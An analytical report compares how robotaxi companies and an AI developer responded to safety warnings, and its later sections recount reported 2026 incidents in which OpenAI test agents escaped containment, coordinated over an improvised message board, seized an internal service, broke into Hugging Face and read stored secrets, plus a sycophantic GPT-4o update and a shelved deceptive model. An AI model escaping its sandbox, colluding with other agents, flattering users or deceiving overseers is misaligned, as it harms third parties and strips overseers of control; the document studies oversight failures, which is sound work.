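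Uber's cars had traveled the test route about 50,000 times. If no one had died on those trips, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the risk of a death at about one in 17,000 trips. A fleet making 400 trips a day would complete 17,000 in about six weeks. The cars had run with one operator only since the previous fall, so the earlier trips did not test that arrangement.

### From the restart to the sale

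Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state a week later. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Each car had two operators and a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software no longer delayed braking, and in Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

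Volvo's emergency brakes were also back on. Uber's engineers had changed the frequency of their own radars and worked with Volvo to decide which system should have priority. Once Uber stopped driving, solving the conflict that had led it to switch off the brakes took less than nine months.

Uber also created a safety department separate from the engineers developing the cars and allowed any employee to ask for testing to stop. The NTSB judged that these changes began to address the problems it had found. The changes were thorough, but Uber made them after a death, when it needed Pennsylvania's authorization to resume testing in Pittsburgh.

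Uber continued its self-driving program after the crash. In 2019, SoftBank, Toyota and Denso paid $1bn for about 14% of the self-driving unit, which valued it at $7.25bn. But Chapman and Hull (2020) report in *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* that the unit was spending roughly $500m a year and would have run out of money by the end of 2021. Investors privately urged Uber's chief executive to reconsider, and in December 2020 Uber handed the unit to Aurora, a smaller competitor, and invested $400m in Aurora in exchange for a 26% stake.

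The sale to Aurora de-escalated Uber's commitment, since Uber no longer had to fund the whole program. The technology mostly changed owners, as Aurora gained hundreds of engineers and planned to start with driverless trucks. The sale came nearly three years after the death in Tempe, and the long wait for any revenue explains its timing better than safety concerns do.

### Cruise: what the car did after the collision

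Cruise, which General Motors bought in 2016, began carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco in 2021. By August 2023, the city's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases of Cruise and Waymo robotaxis interfering with its work. State regulators nevertheless allowed both companies to charge for rides at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck on an emergency call, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Halving the fleet would roughly halve the number of accidents without reducing the accident rate per mile.

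On October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The engineering firm Exponent found that the car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but an error in its map kept it from detecting this. Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on.

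The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the aftermath of the crash, and Cruise filed the firm's report with a state regulator (Cruise, 2024). At 3:45 the morning after the crash, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with a woman underneath it. More than 100 employees had access to this information before Cruise met officials later that day. Notes from one preparatory meeting record a company lawyer calling the movement the "biggest issue candidly".

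Cruise's representatives decided to play a 45-second video without explaining what it showed. In three of the four meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon, Cruise staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman. Cruise sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, within hours, but did not give it to the DMV for ten days.

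The same day, engineers asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the cars' overall record did not justify grounding them. Vogt called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

Cruise said the crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 200,000 miles a week would have about a 4% chance of injuring another pedestrian in any given week. But the engineers were asking what a car would do after hitting someone, and the five million miles included only one test of that, which the car had failed. Grounding the fleet briefly would have cost Cruise some fares, while continuing to operate it carried a small but avoidable risk that another car would drag someone.

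### Safety, trust or money

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. It said that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging and that the DMV had learned of it from another agency. In November, Cruise recalled its cars to change how they responded to collisions. By January 2024, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating, Smart Cities Dive reports.

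Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead them. GM accepted the criticism of Cruise's leaders. Welch (2024) reports in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that GM hoped this would help get the cars back on the road.

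The finding about intent deserves caution. Cruise and GM commissioned the report, and Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000. The law firm's assignment also excluded the safety of the cars, so it could attribute the suspension only to what Cruise said rather than what the car did, although the DMV's order had also called the cars unsafe.

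Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and the company cut its workforce by 24% in December. A year later, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10bn on it. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save more than $1bn a year.

The software fault was correctable, so it probably did not end Cruise by itself. Lost trust did more damage, because Cruise could not carry passengers without drivers in California while its permit was suspended. This made the cost harder for GM to justify, since the service had almost no revenue and Waymo was winning customers in the same city. If Cruise had described the dragging on October 3, the DMV might still have suspended the permit, but Cruise would have had a better chance of returning before GM lost patience.

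### Tesla: who is supposed to be watching

Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and remains legally responsible for the car. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to two crashes of Teslas on Autopilot, in Florida in 2016 and in California in January 2018. After the first, it recommended in 2017 that Tesla and five other manufacturers find better ways to detect whether drivers are paying attention. The other five replied, but Tesla had not replied by 2020, when the NTSB repeated its recommendation after another California crash killed a driver who had been playing a game on his phone.

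The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, but NHTSA can require a recall. In December 2023, after a two-year investigation by NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, and sent them software with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It had learned of further crashes involving updated cars, and noted that owners had to switch on part of the remedy themselves and could easily switch it off.

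The update may have prevented some crashes even though others followed, because a fleet of two million cars will still have crashes even if a remedy prevents half of those it targets. But drivers who want to look at their phones are also the most likely to switch off a reminder, so an optional remedy will tend to miss the people who most need it.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman and seriously injured her boyfriend. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243m, including $200m in punitive damages. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla argued that he alone was to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla said the verdict was wrong and that it would appeal.

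Both sides have a point. The driver knew he had to watch the road, and he admitted fault. But research on how people monitor automation suggests that some drivers will stop watching no matter how clearly a manufacturer warns them against it, and Tesla could foresee that.

Tesla's broader defense is its crash record. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.69 million miles on Autopilot, one per 963,000 miles when Tesla drivers were not using Autopilot, and a national average of one per 702,000 miles. Critics object that drivers mostly use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and the national figure includes milder crashes that Tesla does not count.

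Differences in road type could make Autopilot look safer even if it had no effect on safety. Suppose every Tesla crashes once per four million miles on highways and once per million miles elsewhere, with or without Autopilot. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, compared with 30% of other miles, Tesla would report one crash per 3.1 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.3 million without it, making Autopilot look more than twice as safe. The gap in Tesla's figures is about sevenfold, so this example would not explain all of it, and Autopilot may well prevent some crashes. Tesla would need to publish comparisons on the same kinds of road to show how many.

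Even a fair comparison would not settle the NTSB's complaint, because Autopilot could be safer on average than ordinary driving and still be involved in deaths that better monitoring would have prevented.

Tesla has since moved further toward automation. In June 2025, it began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. By November 2026, its chief executive, Elon Musk, was justifying the end of Cybertruck production by saying a new robotaxi was more valuable.

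### Waymo: continuing while correcting

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, has recalled its software repeatedly. In December 2023, two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart because their software incorrectly predicted how the truck would move while being towed. Waymo updated the software and formally recalled 444 vehicles in February 2024. Later recalls addressed collisions with a telephone pole, gates and chains.

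The Phoenix collisions show an important difference between robotaxis and human drivers. All the cars run the same software, so a fault that appears twice in an afternoon can appear in every city the company serves, but one successful correction can also reach the whole fleet.

Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. In November 2025, Austin's school district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the company recalled 3,067 vehicles the next month. Waymo reported no collisions and said its whole fleet had been running the corrected software since November 17.

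On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that most of the reported incidents happened after the correction. Because the period after the correction was nearly a year long, this could be true even if violations had become less frequent. For example, if there were 10 violations in the three months before a correction and 15 in the 12 months after it, most would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than 60%. NHTSA needs to know how often the cars met a stopped school bus and in what share of those encounters they failed to stop.

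Waymo could have protected the children before it eliminated the problem by keeping its cars away from school buses for a few hours a day. This would have been a small burden, and Waymo could have lifted the restriction once the data showed that the correction worked.

### What Waymo's miles can prove

Waymo justifies continuing its program by comparing its cars with human drivers. Its researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo ran the study, but outsiders can check much of it because it used crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

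If the figure is right, stopping would also hurt people. If human drivers would cause 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars would cause 15, sending Waymo's passengers back to human drivers would cause 85 more crashes over that distance. This is a stronger argument for continuing than Uber had in 2018, when it was still training its cars to recognize pedestrians and was not carrying passengers in them.

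The evidence about deaths is weaker because they are rare. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each traffic death. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower. After 56.7 million miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would still be about four times the human rate. Injuries are common enough to compare sooner, but software that prevents most injuries could still make rare, fatal mistakes.

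Waymo's record is also evidence mainly about the roads where the company built it. Waymo drove those 56.7 million miles before it opened freeway rides to the public, and the next serious warnings came on freeways. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways. Three of its cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and another had tried to get around a police car that was slowing traffic. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

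Days after California banned its robotaxis from freeways, Waymo issued two more recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that failed to obey people directing traffic (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole fleet, although another report gave 3,871. Waymo described the recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety and said that nobody had been hurt in a closed lane. It was still working on a fix for the closed-lane fault, so the ban was protecting people from it.

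### Which outside powers changed decisions

| Outside power | Where it acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety board recommendations | Tesla, from 2017 | No reply by 2020 |
| Federal recall | Tesla, 2023, and Waymo, 2025 | New software, then inquiries into whether it had worked |
| State permission to drive | Uber, Cruise and Waymo | Cars left the roads concerned |
| Jury verdict | Tesla, 2025 | Damages, which Tesla disputed |
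| Investors or a parent company | Uber, 2020, and Cruise, 2024 | The owner gave up the program |

States acted fastest. Arizona suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death in Tempe. Uber had already stopped them by then, so the suspension mainly kept the company from restarting them there. California suspended Cruise 22 days after the dragging. In contrast, six years passed between the NTSB's first recommendation to Tesla and the recall.

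After a recall, the company designs the correction and usually keeps its cars on the road, and NHTSA has to gather evidence if it doubts the result. A suspension puts the burden of proof on the company, because its cars stay off the road until it satisfies the regulator. Tesla has mostly avoided the threat of suspension because a car with a responsible human driver does not need a driverless permit.

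Regulators can only act on what they know. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, 62 developers had permits to test in California, but only 16 had sent NHTSA the voluntary safety assessment it had requested. Cruise was required to report its crash, but its first two written reports left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

Investors and parent companies were the only outsiders that ended a program outright, but they are a poor safeguard. They had money at stake rather than their own safety, and SoftBank and its partners invested in Uber's program after one of its cars had killed someone. They might equally have closed a safe program that was losing too much money.

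Suspending a whole program does harm if its cars are safer than human drivers, and a regulator who knows this may hesitate. California's freeway ban avoided much of that harm by applying only to the roads where Waymo's cars had run into problems. A regulator can justify a limit like this sooner, and on weaker evidence, than a full suspension.

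## The warnings before OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

Waymo's failures happened on public streets, where police and school districts could see them. AI developers test new models on their own computers, so their staff are usually the first to see a warning. These warnings are often anomalous model behavior, meaning behavior the developer neither intended nor expected.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing left their assigned environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble three times in the previous seven weeks. Most of the public record of what they knew and decided comes from two OpenAI documents dated August 26, a technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

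The tests measured how well the models could hack. OpenAI used the results to decide which safeguards a model needed before release, and it turned some safeguards off during testing to see what the models could do without them.

| Date | What OpenAI staff knew | What they did | What else they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw a model using an unauthorized message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response | Pause the training runs or close the route to the internet |
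| June 27 | On-call staff traced a security alert to a hacking test and the message board | Advised that the run need not stop | Stop the run, or ask whether anyone had seen similar behavior |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that models had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline and began repairs | Investigate the models' behavior as well as the software |
| July 7 | Leaders knew about the takeover but, OpenAI says, not about the message board | Resumed the tests | Wait, or restart a few runs under close watch |
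| July 11–13 | Nobody knew that the models were inside Hugging Face's systems | Let the tests run | Nothing, without better monitoring |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to the models, and then to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face | Stop the tests as soon as the alert came |

### From the first sighting to the restart

OpenAI does not identify the team that saw the forbidden internet access in late May, or say whom the team told. OpenAI was then training new research models, including the one that later led the intrusion. During one of that model's training runs, attempts to probe off-limits parts of the system became more common. Some attempts earned a reward, which reinforces such behavior. Continuing to train the model therefore risked making it more prone to probing, as well as leaving a gap in its containment.

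By June 27, the on-call staff had found that models were using an improvised message board to communicate and to move through OpenAI's network. The models had also gained administrator-level control of an internal service on June 26, but OpenAI does not indicate that staff discovered this before July 5.

OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons for letting the run continue. They may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms, much as the fialuridine investigators expected successful treatment to raise liver enzymes. That would explain why they tolerated the alert but not the message board, because in most tests OpenAI meant its agents (copies of a model that each work on a task) to stay isolated from one another. The staff also needed to know whether the models could get out of OpenAI's network. The late-May team had already seen forbidden internet access, but nothing OpenAI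 has published suggests that the on-call staff knew this.

Stopping one test run usually costs little. If stopping would have cost OpenAI $1m in lost time and prevented a $50m intrusion, it was the right choice whenever the chance of an intrusion was above 2%. But judging the advice fairly also requires knowing how many similar alerts the staff handled, which OpenAI has not published. If 999 in 1,000 were harmless, stopping for every one would have cost far more than it saved.

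The July 5 warning was much clearer because responders found that models had taken over an internal service. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the models had used to take it over, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. Rebuilding the service also happened to clear the message board. These steps repaired the software but did not address why the models had attacked it or what else they might try.

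OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, the models reached the internet again, less than two days after the rebuilt service had come online. It had blocked three early attempts to reach outside addresses, but three blocked attempts are almost no evidence that a barrier works. By the same 95% bound as before, the next attempt could still have had a 63% chance of succeeding.

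OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents when it restarted, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It could have restarted in stages, as drug researchers do with sentinel volunteers. A small restart would have limited the damage and let staff read a few dozen transcripts much more closely, though it might have missed the problem, since only about 1,200 agents ended up using the new message board.

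### The week nobody noticed

METR reports that between July 8 and July 13, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many of its main training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitoring by studying this incident, so the monitoring may work less well on other incidents.

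Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of its own models' role until a week after the breach. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's Michael Dalton gave a similar account, saying that staff did not realize the models had broken out "for a second time" until Hugging Face's announcement. His wording implies that some staff knew about the first breakout.

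At 12:03 UTC on July 19, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems finally led the company to the models. By 14:43, the models were reading 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Responders stopped the active tests soon after they began investigating, and did much of the containment work in the first hours of July 20. Later that day they connected the activity to Hugging Face, and OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

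OpenAI has since told responders to pause any activity that triggers one of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It also aims to notify them within 30 minutes after the behavior is discovered. If OpenAI had applied both limits to the July 19 alert, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:00, well before the models read the secrets.

### What two employees had told executives

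The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the incident because they worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

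杨 (2026) gives OpenAI's reply in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the article. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He conceded that it needs to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. In the remarks 杨 reports, Pusateri did not deny that the exchange with the two employees took place.

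Executives did answer the employees, so saying they were overruled for the sake of speed may be more accurate than saying they were ignored, as the newspaper does. The employees had warned about monitoring during tests, the same gap that OpenAI acknowledged in August. The company had months to close it, whereas Uber had five days to act on Robbie Miller's email.

In hindsight, the warning looks more distinctive than it may have been. A company as large as OpenAI receives many internal complaints, and newspapers rarely report the ones that were not followed by an incident. The published extracts also do not show which tests the employees meant or whether they wrote before or after the late-May sighting.

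Even so, the release date was a weak reason to proceed. OpenAI needed the tests to find out how dangerous its models were, so skipping them would have been a mistake. But it could have postponed both the tests and the release until it had better monitoring, which would have delayed the release without giving customers an untested model.

In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) blames greed and calls for new management. The emails show that executives put speed ahead of a safety request, but not that they expected anything like the intrusion, which would be a much more serious charge.

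### What the outside inquiry covered

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the incident. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, along with the contents of the message board. Their report is therefore strong evidence about the models, but it contains little about the staff.

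OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the late-May sighting and the July 19 detection. Virtually all of the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The June 27 advice and the July 7 restart fell within the period, but the seven agreed questions were about the models, including how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of the company's own investigation.

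The three researchers spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mainly about the models' behavior and how OpenAI had compiled the data. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. So no published outside inquiry has confirmed OpenAI's account of who knew what.

METR discloses other limits. Its researchers had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions to keep companies willing to invite investigators in, though it stands by its conclusions.

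Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they could see. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts for the last visit, but more transcripts could not answer questions about staff decisions. The law firm's report on Cruise had the opposite gap, since it examined what employees said and did but not whether the cars were safe.

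### Escalation, normalization or lost information

OpenAI kept testing after evidence that the tests were unsafe, which fits the broad definition of escalation of commitment. The executives' reply to the two employees is the best evidence that commitment to a plan was why OpenAI continued, because it answered a safety concern by citing a release date.

The later decisions fit this explanation less well. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the intrusion, so the on-call staff were under no obvious deadline pressure to protect its test. Nothing published suggests that they had a personal stake in it either. After July 5, leaders interrupted the tests and made repairs, although the outage gave them little choice about the interruption. Sunk costs and self-justification could still have influenced the restart, but there is no direct public evidence of either.

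Normalization of deviance would require that OpenAI staff had gradually come to accept behavior the company's rules forbade. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) examine the incident in *Deviant Machines* using theories from criminology and safety research, and conclude that normalization "remains a hypothesis". They argue that one episode cannot show repeated acceptance and that the record of OpenAI's decisions is too short to test the idea.

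Staff let the work continue three times within this one episode, in late May, on June 27 and on July 7. This would show normalization only if the later decisions relied on the earlier ones, as they did at NASA. At OpenAI, different groups seem to have made the decisions, and at least the leaders in July apparently didn't know what the other groups had seen.

There are still reasons to take the normalization hypothesis seriously. OpenAI describes models cheating on tests as a long-standing problem that it constantly works to fix, so staff may have treated a new danger as a familiar nuisance. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. Companies may have grown used to weak containment, or they may have underestimated what new models could do. Internal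 records could help distinguish these possibilities. If they show that staff closed a series of similar alerts with shorter and shorter explanations, that would support normalization.

The third explanation, that information never reached the people who could act on it, has the most support. On-call staff knew about the message board on June 27. OpenAI says that eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or the significance of the agents' communication. Vaughan called this structural secrecy. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly describe the seven weeks from the first message to the outage as an "incubation period", the sociologist Barry Turner's term for a time when warnings build up unrecognized.

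This is also the most comfortable explanation for OpenAI's leaders, and it comes from their own company. It leaves open whether they never received the earlier reports or received them and did not grasp their significance. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe the late-May warning both ways, writing in one place that staff did not pass it up the chain and in another that they did but got no adequate response. Better reporting channels would solve the problem only if the warnings were not reaching leaders.

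Missing information cannot fully excuse the restart either. The leaders knew that models had taken control of an internal service, which was reason enough to ask whether anyone had seen related behavior. OpenAI now says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", a firmer admission than the "could have" in its technical report of the same day. The two employees' warning did reach top executives. Lost information is the best explanation for the July 7 restart, but the lack of monitoring looks more like a decision to put speed first.

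More evidence may emerge. Sabin reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve documents. The most useful evidence would be the on-call staff's notes from June 27 and whatever the leaders read before they approved the restart.

OpenAI's new rules mostly aim to keep information from getting lost. They specify when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The 30-minute rule goes further by putting the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue. On June 27, the staff had confirmed the alert was genuine, so the rule would have required them to pause the test if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The rule would do less to address the executives' decision, because alerts can go off only in tests the company has chosen to monitor.

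## Pauses, withdrawals and retraining by AI developers

After the July intrusion, OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a release. The year before, it had withdrawn a model that flattered its users. These decisions all count as de-escalation, but in most of them OpenAI gave up one model or a few weeks and kept its larger plan.

### The testers who doubted GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that one likely cause was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

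Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI, which had no release test for flattery, released the model and later called that the wrong decision.

The users' approval was weak evidence against the testers, since users can like a model because it flatters them. Suppose one update in ten has a serious problem of this kind, and testers complain about 60% of those updates and 20% of the others. A complaint then raises the chance of a serious problem from 10% to 25%. That is enough to justify spending a few days finding out what the testers had noticed, though it may not justify cancelling the update.

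OpenAI reversed the decision quickly, changing the model's standing instructions on the night of April 27 and beginning to restore the previous version the next day. The reversal was easy because OpenAI still had a working earlier version. It also promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behavior, even problems it could not measure precisely. This was a real change to its release checks, but it did not require OpenAI to develop models more slowly.

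### Quarantine and retraining after July

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that had led the attack. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. OpenAI never meant to sell this model, so it lost a research tool and the money spent training it, but not a product. Quarantine preserves the weights, so OpenAI could still study the model or use it again.

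OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part. Sol's agents had copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which the July tests had left out. This is a good reason to treat a product differently from a model under test. But if those safeguards cut the rate of attacks from one agent in 100 to one in 10,000, a million similar tasks would still produce about 100 attacks.

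OpenAI also changed how it trains models. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The company therefore expanded training that rewards agents for recognizing a broken or impossible task and then asking for help or stopping. It is also teaching them to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents.

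Better network barriers would have limited what the July agents could reach, while this training is meant to make agents less likely to try. The training is harder to get right than the barriers, because its grading system has to distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones. If the system rewards stopping too much, models will give up on work they could have finished.

### The August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on August 18. The company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, and behavior that scores well becomes more likely.

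OpenAI gave two reasons, the Hugging Face incident and a finding on August 7 that Astra, its next major model, might be capable enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety framework. The framework is OpenAI's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave a third reason in an interview, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not reliably behave as intended.

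Nobody outside OpenAI ordered the pause. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that in July, other AI executives had demanded more information about the intrusion, and OpenAI had said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review. OpenAI's announcement does not identify who decided to stop the training.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that the pause was also limited, since smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI had separately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, but it fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code. It then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume.

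Besides giving up two weeks of training, OpenAI moved staff to security and alignment and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold without setting an end date. Its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. If the new system covered half of the company's work with models, it would add about 10% to total computing use. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI said it would not pass the cost on to customers.

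The hold on the largest run was a bigger change than the two-week pause. OpenAI said it would first use smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence that its models behaved as intended. The small runs serve the same purpose as the prototype in the earlier example, as long as OpenAI would cancel the large run if the small ones went badly.

Astra itself was not delayed for long. On September 1, 25 days after the first finding, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, the first OpenAI model to do so. The company was still preparing to release it, but with stronger safeguards because of the finding.

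### The September pause

An incident on September 20 soon tested the new safeguards. An internal research model that was supposed to be working offline found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. It used the gap to contact a public chatbot for help with a research question.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown then failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the run continued another two and a half hours before someone stopped it manually. If the alert was severe enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule to apply, the run continued about two hours too long.

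Even so, detection had improved greatly. In July, the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before staff found them through an alert. The remaining weakness was in acting on an alert, and OpenAI could have found that weakness earlier by practicing a shutdown.

After stopping the affected run, OpenAI announced on September 25 a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the reason: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to use. When this assumption turned out to be false, OpenAI stopped other work that relied on it, even though only one run had visibly gone wrong. Cruise had refused to apply that kind of reasoning to its other cars.

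OpenAI also abandoned the affected run and wrote off whatever it had cost, so sunk costs did not control the decision. It kept the goal, however, and planned a new run with more alignment training. According to the Chinese article *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, the training already penalized this sort of escape, so adding a penalty would not have been enough.

Before resuming, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack its own defenses to look for others. Work resumed on October 1, so the wider pause lasted at most 11 days, or six if it began with the announcement. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had tightened security and barred internet access.

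Those conditions required OpenAI to justify restarting, but OpenAI decided for itself whether it had met them. On October 22, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*. The findings show that OpenAI's own checks had missed some vulnerabilities, but they don't prove that the restart was premature, because a model in training may not have been able to reach those vulnerabilities.

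### A cancelled release and its replacement

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

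Of these decisions, this is the clearest example of a test working as intended. OpenAI gave up a scheduled release of GPT-6.1 because of how the model behaved, before customers had used it. It had gone ahead with GPT-4o when testers had doubts but the formal results looked good. GPT-6.1's formal results were bad, so this decision does not show what OpenAI would do if testers had doubts about a model that passed.

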